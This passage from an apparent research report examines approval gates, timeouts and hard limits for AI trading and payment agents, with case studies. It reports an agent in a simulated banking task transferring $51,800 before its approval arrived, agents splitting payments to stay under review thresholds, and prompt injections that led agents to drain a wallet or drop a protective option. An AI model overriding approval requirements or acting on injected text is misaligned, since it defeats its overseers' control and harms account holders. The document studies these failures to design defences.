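If the agent submits an order for approval at 15:55 with a ten-minute window, the US market closes halfway through. An approval at 16:03 may leave the order waiting until the next morning, when the stock could open at a very different price. After a Friday close, the wait lasts all weekend. Zhang's cards show the operator a warning when the market is closed and the order will fill at the next open.

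A simple rule is to close each request at the end of its window or at the end of trading, whichever comes first. If the agent proposes an order overnight, the software can hold it until the market opens, update the price, repeat the checks and then start the timeout. The software needs a calendar of holidays and early closes to do this.

If a fixed closing time is the only limit, some requests stay open much longer than others. Meow's payment requests expire at 4:00 Eastern Time on the day after someone initiates them. This gives almost 28 hours to a payment made just after midnight and only about four to one made just before, though Meow describes the window as approximately 24 hours regardless of when the payment is submitted. If stock orders expired only at the market close, a 9:30 request would have six and a half hours and a 15:55 request would have five minutes.

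### What existing systems use

Published settings for how long a request stays open range from 30 seconds to no limit. Both extremes come from open-source trading software, in argo-trading's *Order Confirmation* and a guide called *Trade Approvals*. Kova Wallet, a cryptocurrency wallet for agents, and the custody company Fireblocks fall between them. Fireblocks' *Transaction Timeout Configuration* covers transactions, and its *Approval and signing notification expiration* adds the limits for administrative changes.

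| System | What waits for approval | Window |
|---|---|---|
| argo-trading | Trading orders | 30 seconds by default |
| Kova Wallet | Larger transactions by agents | 10 minutes in its example |
| Ripple | Custody transactions and settings | 1 hour by default, adjustable from 5 minutes to 24 hours |
| Fireblocks | Custody transactions | Usually 2 hours by default, adjustable from 5 minutes to 24 hours |
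| Meow | Payments | Until 4:00 the next day |
| Fireblocks | Changes to approval policy | 7 days |
| Cloudflare | General agent workflows | 7 days in its example |
| *Trade Approvals* | Trading orders | No expiry |

The default timeout in argo-trading is 30 seconds because waiting for confirmation blocks the thread on which the engine runs. A reviewer with a median response time of 10 minutes would answer only about 3% of requests within 30 seconds. The timeout is also shorter than the 38.6-second median review, so it suits only someone who is already watching the screen and needs little context. Although the timeout rejects orders, the engine defaults to confirming every order automatically if a user turns on manual confirmation without connecting the code that asks for it.

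Ripple used to give every request 60 minutes. It added the choice of windows after customers said that different operations needed different response times. It suggests 5 to 30 minutes for time-sensitive trading and 4 to 24 hours for high-value transactions that need a thorough review. The longer windows suit transfers better than trades, because the price a trade depends on may no longer be available by the time someone approves it.

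At Fireblocks, one clock covers approval, signing and sending, and it starts when the transaction is created. If the approvers take 1 hour and 55 minutes of a two-hour window, only five minutes remain for signing and sending. The software that creates a transaction can also set its timeout, overriding the company's general setting. An agent with direct access could therefore choose its own deadline, up to 24 hours, unless the gate fixes the value.

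The guide *Trade Approvals* describes a system in which orders awaiting approval never expire. It warns that these orders may go stale and that the system may generate duplicates while they wait. It suggests that users adopt their own rule, such as rejecting any order more than four hours old, and that they review orders once or twice a day, in the morning and at midday. These suggestions conflict, because an order generated after the midday review would wait until the next morning. An automatic four-hour expiry would cancel every such order unread unless the reviewer added another session before the market closed.

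## When is rejection the wrong default?

An account can lose money because a request expired. In the running example, if the 1,000 shares had fallen to $45 and the agent's request to sell them expired, the account would still hold them and could lose more. A hedge, a trade meant to gain when another holding loses, can also be left incomplete if the reviewer approves its first order but misses the second.

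An expired request can also leave an intraday margin deficit unpaid. According to *Understanding the New Intraday Margin Requirements* by FINRA, which oversees US brokers, this deficit arises when an account has too little equity to cover its open positions. Closing a position can reduce the deficit, because FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-10* (2026) lets brokers count the released margin against it. If the closing order expires while awaiting approval, the deficit remains. ACA Group's *FINRA Ends the Pattern Day Trader Rule* states that a customer who makes a practice of leaving deficits unpaid past the fifth business day cannot, for 90 days, add to borrowing or to short positions, which are bets on a falling price made by selling borrowed shares.

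Futures exchanges face a similar choice when a trading firm's connection drops. Many offer a service that automatically cancels the firm's open orders. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry's trade body, FIA, recommends making this service optional, because cancelling can reduce a firm's risk or add to it.

### Comparing the cost of each default

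The better default depends on how often unanswered requests are bad and what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the share of unanswered requests that are bad, *L* the loss if a bad one executes and *G* the loss if a good one lapses. Executing every unanswered request costs *pL* on average, and rejecting every one costs (1 − *p*)*G*. Rejection is cheaper when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*, which rearranges to *p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

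If the request for the agent's $100,000 purchase lapses and the agent has to buy the 2,000 shares later at 10 cents more, the account loses $200. If the purchase goes through and the stock halves, the account loses $50,000. For the sale of the 1,000 shares, a lapse is the more expensive mistake. It costs the account $20,000 if the stock falls another $20, while an unnecessary sale costs $500 if the agent has to buy the shares back 50 cents higher.

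In AllPath, the operator approved eleven of the twelve stock orders that reached the queue. If the other order was the only bad one, *p* was about 8%.

| | Speculative purchase | Stop-loss sale |
|---|---|---|
| *G*, the loss if a good request lapses | $200 | $20,000 |
| *L*, the loss if a bad request executes | $50,000 | $500 |
| Reject by default if *p* is above | 0.4% | 98% |
| Average cost of rejecting when *p* is 8% | $184 | $18,400 |
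| Average cost of executing when *p* is 8% | $4,000 | $40 |

Twelve orders are a tiny sample, but a rough estimate is enough here. If 8% of requests are bad, rejection would still be the cheaper default for the purchase even if a lapse cost twenty times as much. For the sale, rejection would be cheaper only if nearly every request were bad.

The relevant *p* is the share among unanswered requests, which may differ from the share among all requests. If requests expire only because the reviewer is asleep, the two shares should be similar. If she tends to ignore trades she dislikes, the unanswered ones will be worse than average. A firm can check by having someone judge a sample of expired requests.

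### What the formula leaves out

Averages are a poor guide when a few losses are enormous. Suppose a bad order usually loses $500, but one in a thousand loses $10 million. The average loss is then about $10,500, and with *G* at $200 the threshold falls from 29% to about 2%. A firm could easily miss this, because a log of 100 bad orders has a 90% chance of containing no $10 million losses. Even the correct average is little use to an investor who would be bankrupted by one such loss.

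The formula also treats *p* as fixed, but an attacker can change it. If silence means "execute", someone who has hijacked the agent can submit a bad order at 3 a.m., when nobody will answer. Almost every unanswered request might then be bad, regardless of the rate in last month's log. With a reject default, an attacker can instead stop the account from selling by blocking the reviewer's notifications.

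Reviewers may also miss requests when missing them is most expensive. In a crash, an agent may ask to sell many holdings at once, and a reviewer who can read only some of the requests will let the rest expire.

### How banks set the default for suspect cheques

Banks have long offered business customers a choice of defaults through positive pay. The customer gives the bank a list of the cheques it has issued, and the bank compares each cheque presented against the list. The Federal Reserve's *In-Clearing Check Fraud Prevention* describes a $14,750 cheque that a company sent to a supplier. Someone stole the cheque and changed the payee. The paying bank's system flagged the mismatch, and its fraud analysts returned the cheque.

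With positive pay, the customer usually decides whether the bank should pay a cheque that doesn't match the customer's list. J.P. Morgan's *Fraud Protection Services Go-To Guide* (2026) sets a deadline of 4 p.m. local time, after which the bank returns every undecided cheque and may charge a fee. The same guide describes a second service, formerly called reverse positive pay, with the opposite default. The customer supplies no list, and the bank flags every cheque at or above an amount the customer chose. The bank then pays any flagged cheque that the customer hasn't decided on by 4 p.m.

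The guide doesn't explain the difference, but the formula may account for it. Suppose returning a genuine $14,750 cheque costs the company $150 in fees and time spent placating the supplier. Returning undecided cheques by default is then cheaper than paying them if more than about 1% are fraudulent. The rate among mismatched cheques could well be higher than that, even though some are false alarms caused by the bank's system misreading handwriting or italics. A cheque flagged only for its size hasn't failed any test. If one in a thousand such cheques is forged, paying costs about $15 per cheque on average, while returning costs about $150.

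The default can also depend on whether money is entering or leaving the account. In Community Bank's *What if I miss the cutoff time for Positive Pay*, cheques and electronic debits still undecided at the cutoff are returned unpaid, while undecided electronic credits go through. Some banks let the customer choose. Fidelity Bank's *Cash Management* (2024) describes a pay-or-return default that the customer can set when enrolling an account.

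### Exempting orders that reduce risk

A trading gate could likewise apply different defaults to purchases and exits, or let exits skip the queue. Many trading controls already favour exits. On Option Alpha, a platform for trading bots, position limits restrict how many positions a bot can open but not how many it can close. AllPath's caps on order value never block orders to close an option position. According to Bitnomial's *Order Entry Risk Management*, the exchange still accepts orders that liquidate an account's holdings when the account's position limits are set to zero. FIA notes that even a kill switch may allow risk-reducing orders while blocking the rest.

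The software can't identify these orders by checking whether they are sales. Alpaca's *Understanding FINRA’s New Intraday Margin Rule and the End of PDT* explains that a customer may still close a short position during the 90-day margin restriction, and closing one means buying. Conversely, selling 1,500 shares from an account that holds 1,000 would leave it 500 shares short. The account's exposure would be smaller, but it would lose money if the stock rose, and there would be no limit to the loss.

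An exemption for exits should count orders that are still open, as FIA recommends for position limits. If the account holds 1,000 shares and the agent submits two orders to sell 1,000 shares each, either order alone would only close the position, but together they would create a short position of 1,000 shares. For a stock the account owns, a workable rule is to let the agent sell without approval only as many shares as the account holds, minus those already in open sell orders. With 600 of the 1,000 shares in open sell orders, it could sell another 400.

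Hedges are harder to classify because they reduce risk only if two prices move together. Suppose the agent protects $50,000 of one company's stock by shorting $50,000 of a fund that tracks the whole market. If the stock falls 5% while the market rises 2%, the account loses $2,500 on the stock and another $1,000 on the hedge. Closing a hedge can also be risky. If the account owns shares and a put option, which is a right to sell them at a fixed price, selling the put closes a position but removes the shares' protection. Software would have to assess the whole account to detect this, and the result would depend on a model of how prices move. It is safer to exempt only plain exits and send hedges to the reviewer.

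Option Alpha warns that even closing a position in a thinly traded market can put more capital at risk than the bot allocated when it opened the position. A hijacked agent could also use the exemption to sell everything at poor prices. Exempt orders therefore still need a price limit and a daily cap, although the limit may leave shares unsold if the price falls quickly.

The reviewer can also approve the exit in advance. When the agent proposes to buy at $50, the same request can include an order to sell if the price falls to $45. She decides on both before the account owns the shares, and the broker can hold the stop-loss order without waiting for her again. The exit needs another review only if the agent proposes to change it, for example by lowering the trigger to $40.

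### Trades with several parts

Some trades combine several orders, called legs, that make sense only together. Suppose the agent sells a call option, which gives the buyer the right to purchase 100 shares at $50, and buys another call at $55 to limit the possible loss. If the stock reaches $80, the option it sold costs the account $3,000 and the option it bought brings in $2,500, for a net loss of $500 before counting the option prices. If the reviewer approves the sale but the request to buy the second option times out and is rejected, the account loses $3,000.

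The gate should therefore treat all the legs as one request with one deadline, and require new approval if any leg changes. The software's limits should also apply to the whole trade, because a cap on single orders might block only the protective leg. Exchanges and regulators already assess such trades together in some respects. Cboe's *Pre-Trade Limits* measures the size of a spread order, which combines several legs, by its largest leg. CME Group's *Globex Credit Controls* accepts or refuses these orders based on a discounted value for the whole spread. For some strategies with a reduced margin requirement, FINRA lets brokers treat legs as simultaneous if they are executed at nearly the same time.

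The legs may execute separately even if they were approved together. If the exchange accepts the spread as one order, the legs fill in proportion. If the agent has to send them separately, it should buy the protective option first. If the sale then fails, the account can lose at most the price of that option. The request should also state what happens if only one leg fills, such as trying the second for two minutes and then selling the first. Otherwise the agent would need a new approval to repair the trade, and that request could expire too.

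### Other outcomes when a request expires

Rejecting and executing are only two of the possibilities. This table compares them with the main alternatives.

| Outcome | What the software does | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Cancels the request | A needed exit or hedge never happens |
| Execute | Carries out the request | Bad orders go through unreviewed |
| Skip | Does nothing this time but lets the agent ask again in its next cycle | Requests repeat until someone approves one carelessly |
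| Hold | Keeps the request open | The request goes stale |
| Escalate | Sends the request to another person | The delay grows, and the second person may be away too |
| Safe state | Carries out steps that a person agreed in advance | The steps may not suit the situation |

HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, a guide to agents that work with industrial data, lists the first three as "reject", "continue" and "skip". By default, an action awaiting approval goes ahead after five minutes without a response. HiveMQ recommends rejection for high-impact actions, and its worked example applies this to an emergency stop on a production line. The agent reports that a measurement has failed quality checks and asks to halt the line. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the software rejects the request and the line keeps running. As with a stop-loss, rejecting by default could cause large losses if the fault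 is serious.

*Right to History* (2026) describes a system that treats a timeout as a rejection only if the operator has configured one, so a request can stay on hold because no timeout was set. The agent loses a fifth of the budget it had reserved if its request is rejected or expires, which discourages frivolous requests. In Fatmi's Faramesh, either a person or new information can resolve a deferred action, so a request to sell could lapse because the price has recovered.

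Escalation is most useful when both kinds of mistake are expensive. If a second person always answers correctly, her answer saves the average cost of the better default, which is the smaller of *pL* and (1 − *p*)*G*. That saving is only $184 for the purchase and $40 for the sale in the earlier table, which hardly justifies waking a colleague. But if 20% of requests for a $20,000 payment to a new supplier are fraudulent, and letting a legitimate one lapse would cost $5,000, either default costs $4,000 on average, so a correct answer saves $4,000.

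The second person also needs time to understand the request. Hsu and colleagues recommend measuring how long people take to acknowledge a handoff and to gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime. Escalating before the deadline gives the second person some of that time. With a ten-minute window, the software could alert a colleague after five minutes. J.P. Morgan's *How to use check fraud protection* describes an optional alert sent an hour before the cut-off, though it goes to customers who have subscribed, not automatically to a second person.

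Escalation still needs a default for when no one responds. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an escalated action stays suspended until the higher authority responds. If that person is also away, an escalated order to sell a falling stock is not executed.

A safe state can serve as that final step. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) gives each approval task a deadline, after which the system follows a safe default set by policy. For the investment account, the policy might cancel the agent's open purchases, refuse new ones and leave existing stop-loss orders in place. For a half-built hedge, it might complete the hedge within a price limit or unwind it. Anyone who can keep the reviewer from answering can also trigger these steps, so the owner should include only those that would be tolerable at a bad moment. Pausing purchases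 would usually be tolerable, but selling every holding at the market price would not.

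## Which failures does the gate stop, and which get past it?

An approval gate can stop only failures that appear in a request and that the reviewer can recognise there. A reviewer can usually catch an order with an extra zero, but not a fault in the software that sends approved orders, because the request doesn't show it. This table sorts the main failures by mechanism.

| Failure | What reaches the reviewer | Control best placed to stop it | If nobody answers |
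|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantity | An order of an unusual size | Hard block | The order expires |
| Malicious text | An odd order, or one that looks routine | Hard block on possible loss and on recipients | The order expires |
| Runaway loop | A flood of requests, or none if the fault lies after the gate | Automatic kill switch | Requests expire, but a fault after the gate continues |
| Many small orders | Nothing | Hard block on the running total | The orders go through |
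| Poor investment judgment | A valid order with a plausible reason | Reviewer | The order expires |
| Failure with no request | Nothing | Alerts for things that should have happened | The failure continues |

### Wrong quantities

An agent can misplace a digit, confuse shares with dollars or rely on a number it has misread or invented. If the agent in the running example asks for 20,000 shares instead of 2,000, at $50 each, the order is worth $1 million and the $150,000 hard block stops it. If it asks for 2,900, the order is worth $145,000 and passes every limit. Only the reviewer could catch that mistake, and only if the request states the intended result, such as a total holding of 3,000 shares.

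In a widely reported mistake on 22 February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency and instead sent its entire holding of one token. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) puts the amount at about a quarter of a million dollars, a figure that comes from the agent itself. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written by the agent's creator under the name pashpashpash, values the tokens at roughly $450,000. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* gives $441,000, but also reports that the recipient sold them within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000, so the higher figures overstate what a quick sale could have raised.

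The creator traces the mistake to a software crash and says no attacker tricked the agent. Days earlier, strangers had launched the token and put 5% of its supply, about 52 million tokens, in the agent's wallet. The crash forced the creator to start a new session, and the agent lost track of those tokens. When someone asked for about $320, the agent bought roughly $300 worth of tokens and checked its balance only afterwards. It assumed all 52 million tokens were its new purchase and sent them.

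A hard block on transfers above $1,000 would have stopped this transfer at any hour. An approval gate with the same threshold would have held it for the creator, and a default-reject timeout would have cancelled it if the creator was asleep. A reviewer would have needed to see the dollar value to catch the error. Each token was worth less than a cent, so a transfer of millions of tokens was not obviously wrong, although a $320 tip would have taken only about 37,000. Prices for new tokens can be unreliable, so a second block could limit the share of a holding that leaves in one transfer. Even a low limit would have allowed the intended tip, which was less than 0.1% of the agent's tokens.

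The creator had also told the agent to "make no mistakes", according to Finder. Instructions like this, even more specific ones, are weaker than limits in code. In a simulated market described in *TradeGauntlet* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 posted prices to buy and sell. Some of its new orders triggered alerts because they matched its own earlier ones, which regulators can treat as sham trading. A reminder in the prompt cut the rate of these alerts by a little over half, while hard blocks cut it to zero.

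### Orders prompted by malicious text

Trading agents read news, social media posts and the output of other software, and an attacker may have written any of it. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that fabricated news changed 62% of trading decisions, while injected commands changed 14%. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model.

Some prompt injections produce requests that would look strange to any attentive reviewer. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) describes an attacker who posted a Morse code prompt on X that led the chatbot Grok and a linked agent, Bankrbot, to transfer 3 billion tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000. A reviewer would probably have questioned a transfer that large with no business reason. A list of permitted recipients, enforced in code, could have stopped it without a reviewer.

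Other attacks produce orders that look normal. In their survey of options agents, Wang and Saxena describe an agent that plans to sell a put option at $100 and buy another at $95 as protection, collecting a net $1 a share. One contract covers 100 shares, so the account can lose at most $400. An article then leads the agent to conclude that the protective option reduces returns. If the agent drops it and still collects $1 a share, the possible loss rises to $9,900.

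The reviewer sees an ordinary order to sell one put for a premium. She doesn't see the article, which may contain nothing false, since the protective option usually expires worthless. Two broker services in the survey require the customer to approve every order but allow orders with unlimited possible losses.

Software can calculate the worst possible loss on such an order exactly, so a hard block suits this attack better than a reviewer. Only 4 of the 22 systems that could place orders computed and enforced a maximum loss before entry. Ten enforced some kind of limit outside the model, but a limit on order size alone may not stop the unprotected put. None of the 26 systems in the survey verified the sources of the text they read or checked market data against a second source.

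### Runaway loops and Knight Capital

The gate contains a loop that starts in the agent. An agent that submits the same purchase 1,000 times creates 1,000 requests but no trades, and a default-reject timeout eventually rejects them. Reviewers may miss a legitimate request among the duplicates, which is one reason to limit resubmissions. A loop in the software after the gate, however, can turn one approved order into thousands.

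This happened to Knight Capital, a US broker, on 1 August 2012, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the SEC, the US securities regulator. When Knight installed new code on the eight servers of its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges, a technician missed one server. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

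Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold so that it could stop when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't retest the old function. When customers' orders reached the eighth server with the setting switched on, Power Peg kept sending new orders to the market even after the customers' orders had been filled.

The router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up long about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short about $3.15 billion in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million. It also paid $12 million to settle the first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control such risks (SEC, 2013).

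Nobody could have reviewed these trades one by one, because they averaged nearly 1,500 a second. At the 38.6-second median that Hossain and colleagues measured for reading an agent's log, 4 million reviews would take about 43,000 hours, or more than 20 years of 40-hour weeks. A person could have reviewed the 212 customer orders, but that would not have helped because nothing was wrong with them. Knight's existing checks on incoming orders had the same weakness, since the fault came later.

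The missing control was a hard block at the router's exit. The SEC's example is a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained positions were accumulating, but no automatic control enforced it. At the average pace of the incident, the combined positions would have passed $2 million in under a second.

A manual kill switch would have been slower. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and lagged during heavy trading. They tried to find the fault while the router was still sending orders. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes, so a loop like this needs a kill switch that triggers automatically.

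Even when a kill switch is used promptly, it can leave payments and approval requests pending. In an example from *TrustBound* (2026), a business pauses its booking agent after a $200 hotel payment gets no reply, but the payment may still be waiting at the payment provider and may go through minutes later. Under a rule in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), stopping an agent withdraws all its open approval requests, so a late tap on "approve" does nothing.

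### A gate on software releases and restarts

An approval gate before trading began could have helped Knight. The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server and averted the incident, but Knight had no written procedure requiring one. Knight began installing the code on 27 July, so a second technician would have had several days to check it.

A release gate would keep the new function off until that technician confirmed that all eight servers ran the same version. If nobody confirmed it before the market opened, the function would stay off. One careful decision would cover every order the new code later handled, and the technician could take hours to make it because it wouldn't depend on a current price. The technician would still need a server-by-server comparison, since a message reading "installation complete" could have led them to approve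 the release without seeing the problem.

"Reject" would also have needed a careful definition, because reinstalling the previous version could have spread the fault. During the incident, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still held Power Peg, so incoming orders activated it there too. To reject safely, the gate would have had to refuse customer orders that used the new setting.

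Knight also had a warning that morning. Between about 8:01 and the market open at 9:30, its systems sent staff 97 emails about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. If the error had instead locked the router until someone investigated and approved a restart, ignoring the emails would have kept the router shut at 9:30. But a false alarm would also have stopped a router that handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares.

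### Many small orders below the threshold

If the gate applies only to orders above $20,000, an agent can buy $100,000 of stock in ten orders of $10,000 without triggering an approval request, whether it is avoiding review or following a strategy of small trades. A running total like the one in Kodathala and colleagues' gateway prevents this by counting the orders together, and it can also be used to block orders outright.

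Total exposure has to include the positions of every copy of the agent. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) reports on trading agents that each ran in two parallel sessions from 9 May. When an agent opened a position in the second session, 31% of the time it already held one in the same asset and direction in the first. Checking each order or each session separately would miss the combined exposure.

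For very small payments, individual review costs more than it could save. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) measured a median agent payment of $0.007 and estimated that one human review costs 143 times as much, or about $1. For review to cost only 1% of the money spent, each approval would have to cover about $100, or roughly 14,000 payments. It makes more sense for a person to approve a budget and for code to enforce it. When the budget runs out, the agent has to request another, and if nobody answers, the agent can't spend any more.

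Automatic detection can help, but it isn't reliable enough to replace the budget. Srivastava and Paul tested their own company's detectors on simulated payments. The detectors flagged 53% of sessions in which an agent split its spending to stay under a limit, and wrongly flagged 6.5% of honest sessions. They flagged only 3% of sessions in which a genuine seller overcharged, because honest prices also vary. A budget would cap the loss from overcharging but wouldn't reveal which sellers were responsible.

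### Poor investment judgment

A person is best placed to object to a bad investment that breaks no rule, but code can handle the poor judgments that come down to arithmetic. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) examined 6,400 positions that agents had opened and closed, mostly with simulated money. In both calm and volatile markets, the agents typically used leverage of five, taking positions five times as large as the money behind them. The share of positions that the exchange liquidated, or closed because losses had nearly used up that money, rose from 0.7% in the calmest sixth of cases to 4.3% in the most volatile. A hard block could lower the permitted leverage as volatility rises.

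Asking the agents to think about the risk didn't help. Some of them calculated how far the price could move before liquidation, then chose the same position size anyway. Their positions were liquidated 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for agents that didn't state the figure. Barton and colleagues suggest that agents tend to state it when already trading aggressively. A reviewer therefore shouldn't assume that a risk figure in a request influenced the size of the order.

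The remaining disagreements are about the market, such as whether a rising stock will keep rising. Zhang's AllPath is a rare case in which a person judged a working agent's proposals on such questions, and the agent later ran without human approval.

### AllPath with and without human approval

AllPath follows strategy files that contain a reason for each investment and rules for buying and selling. When a rule's conditions are met, ordinary code notifies the operator, places an order in the approval queue or trades automatically within fixed limits, depending on the rule. The nightly review agent runs on Anthropic's Claude models and can't place orders or approve its own proposals during the review.

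Each proposed revision must also pass checks in code. The strategy file must be identical to the version the agent read, and the new version number must be higher. The agent may change the reasons and the rules, but it can't activate a strategy or give itself more authority. The checks don't test whether the new rules are wise.

Zhang ran the nightly revisions first with human approval and then without it:

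| | Human approval, 11–27 August 2026 | Automatic, 27 August–2 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions proposed | 6 | 56 |
| Revisions applied | 4 | 56 |
| Rejected by the operator | 2 | Not applicable |
| Rejected by code | 0 | 0 |
| Time to a decision or change | Median 8.8 hours, maximum 80.7 | About two minutes at most |

The operator rejected two proposed semiconductor purchases that they considered badly timed. One of the four approvals fixed a serious error. A strategy for Nvidia shares was supposed to stop buying when the holding reached 12% of the account. The file gave this limit as 12, but the software measured holdings as decimals, so the limit should have been 0.12. Even an account invested entirely in Nvidia would have measured only 1, so the limit could never take effect. The agent found the mistake and proposed working limits, which the operator approved.

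In the automatic period, the agent rewrote the stated reasons in all 56 revisions and edited existing rules in 49. It showed no clear drift towards greater risk. Four of its edits to selling rules moved a stop-loss closer to the market price, and five moved one further away. The operator later removed 11 of the 19 rules the agent had added. The largest group of these was a single rule for exiting options, which the agent added to four strategies on 31 August and the operator removed from all four on 8 September.

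Zhang interprets this as human review that happened after the change had taken effect. The operator made the removals through AllPath's chat channel, which still required approval. Over the same five weeks, the operator approved 53 of the channel's 57 proposals and rejected one; newer versions replaced the other three. Many approvals would be expected because the operator used the channel to make their own changes, but the counts alone can't rule out the reflexive approval that Hsu and colleagues warn about.

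Waiting for approval also affected the few stock orders that needed it. A note the agent wrote for itself records delays of about 20 to 120 minutes. A rule to sell Micron shares above $1,050 led to a sale at $1,038, and a rule to buy below $1,030 led to a purchase at $1,034. Limit prices would have prevented both trades unless the price returned to the limit.

### What AllPath can and cannot show

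In both periods, the trades that AllPath sent to a broker used simulated money. A second account mirrored the operator's real investments, but AllPath never sent orders for that account anywhere. With savings directly at stake, the operator might have reviewed proposals more carefully, or rejected good ones out of anxiety. The only operator was the paper's first author, who explained the two rejections from memory.

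The periods also ran one after the other, while the market changed. A rising market in August prompted the two proposed purchases that the operator rejected, and such proposals might have been rarer in September. Six proposals are also too few to estimate a rejection rate reliably. If they were independent, two rejections would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 78%. Zhang therefore doesn't claim that either arrangement was safer. The automatic period had a backstop that would have restored human approval after a large fall in the account's value, but it never triggered.

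AllPath also didn't test a strict default-reject timeout, since a request could stay open after its approval link expired. With the ten-minute window from the running example, all six proposals would have expired, because the fastest decision took 11 minutes. The timeout would have blocked the two revisions the operator disliked, along with the correction to the broken Nvidia limit.

There appears to be no published trial of a default-reject timeout in trading. *AESP* (2026) proposes a system for payments by agents that rejects unanswered requests after 30 minutes by default, but it doesn't test how reviewers behave. Timeouts seem uncommon in general agent software too. Four of the five agent harnesses (programs that run agents and connect them to tools) tested for *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* wait indefinitely for approval. Fatmi's 200 trials show that software can deny or defer actions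 when a timeout occurs, but not how many good trades a timeout would cancel or whether reviewers would answer differently if they knew that silence meant "no".

### Failures that generate no request

AllPath's most instructive failure got past the gate because it involved no proposal, so the operator had nothing to approve and there was no timer to expire. All four of AllPath's live strategies were in draft status with inactive stop-losses. The operator eventually found the problem by hand, and AllPath now displays a permanent "not monitored" label on such strategies.

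In another failure, AllPath's software sent options orders while the market was closed. The broker's system returned a success message with no order number. AllPath recorded the orders as submitted and marked five single-use rules as spent, although no trades had taken place. The operator discovered this by reading the log. The software now treats a missing order number as an error.

A misleading label caused a third problem. AllPath showed an order submitted at 16:27 on a Monday as already executed, but the trade went through at 9:34 on Tuesday. The operator was wrong about the account's holdings for those 17 hours. Approving the order correctly didn't prevent this, because the error came after approval.

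Software can detect many of these failures by checking whether expected events have happened. It can alert the operator if a holding has no active stop-loss, a strategy has missed its last scheduled check or an approved order has no broker reference. Lobstar Wilde needed a similar alert. Before its mistaken transfer, the agent had been inactive for more than six hours by the time its creator woke up and noticed.

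An order can also bypass the gate. In the trading platform OpenAlgo, the *Action Center* approval queue holds eligible live orders that arrive with a customer's access key, but internal requests that already carry the broker's credentials may skip it. A firm that assumes its queue covers every order could miss these orders, because they leave no unanswered requests.

In *Bank-World* (2026), a set of simulated banking tasks, an agent had approval to transfer $43,650 but then found evidence that the correct amount was $51,800. It submitted a new request at 9:35 and confirmed at 9:37 that the request was still pending. At 9:38 it transferred the larger amount anyway. The rules required approval first, but the transfer tool didn't enforce them.

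To prevent this, only the gate should hold the credentials needed to send money or orders. As a backup, the software can compare every completed transaction with the approvals and stop the agent if one doesn't match. It has to compare times as well as amounts. In the Bank-World case, the manager approved the $51,800 request at 9:42, about three minutes after the money had gone, so a later check that ignored the time would have found a matching approval.

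## How well do people review requests once approving is routine?

A default-reject timeout blocks only requests that nobody answers in time. If a reviewer does answer, only her judgment can stop an order that has passed the automated checks, and that judgment can fail even when she has plenty of time. Most measurements of how well people review requests come from outside finance, largely from people who supervise coding agents.

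### Why reviewers stop noticing

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many repeated approval requests. Coding agents cause it quickly because many ask before running a command or changing a file. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 people who answered questions about permission requests in a follow-up survey, about 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher, since people tend to overrate their own diligence.

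Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information to judge the action. People rarely post a report when a review works, so these counts don't show how often review fails.

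Automation bias means relying too heavily on a machine's suggestions, and it can affect the first request of the day as easily as the fiftieth. Every request at an approval gate is a suggestion, because the agent has judged the trade to be a good idea and usually gives a reason. Trusting it is often sensible. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes an agent that screens emails for security analysts, and about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts are correct. An analyst who copied those verdicts without opening the emails would be wrong only about one time in 20, but she would catch none of the mistakes she is there to find.

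People also tend to miss things they rarely see. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this on radiologists at work. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening, so that about 1% of all the scans showed cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 scans in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed the first time.

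The second session took place in a laboratory, so the number of cancers wasn't the only difference. But as Evans and colleagues point out, the radiologists had more reason to concentrate when they believed the patients were real.

One explanation is that when problems are rare, people demand stronger evidence before they report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse the misses as this kind of shift in the evidence people require. The shift is reasonable in many settings. Suppose 80% of bad requests and 10% of good ones are unusually large. If half of all requests are bad, a large one has an 89% chance of being bad. If only 1% are bad, the chance falls to 7.5%, so a reviewer who approves a large request will usually be right.

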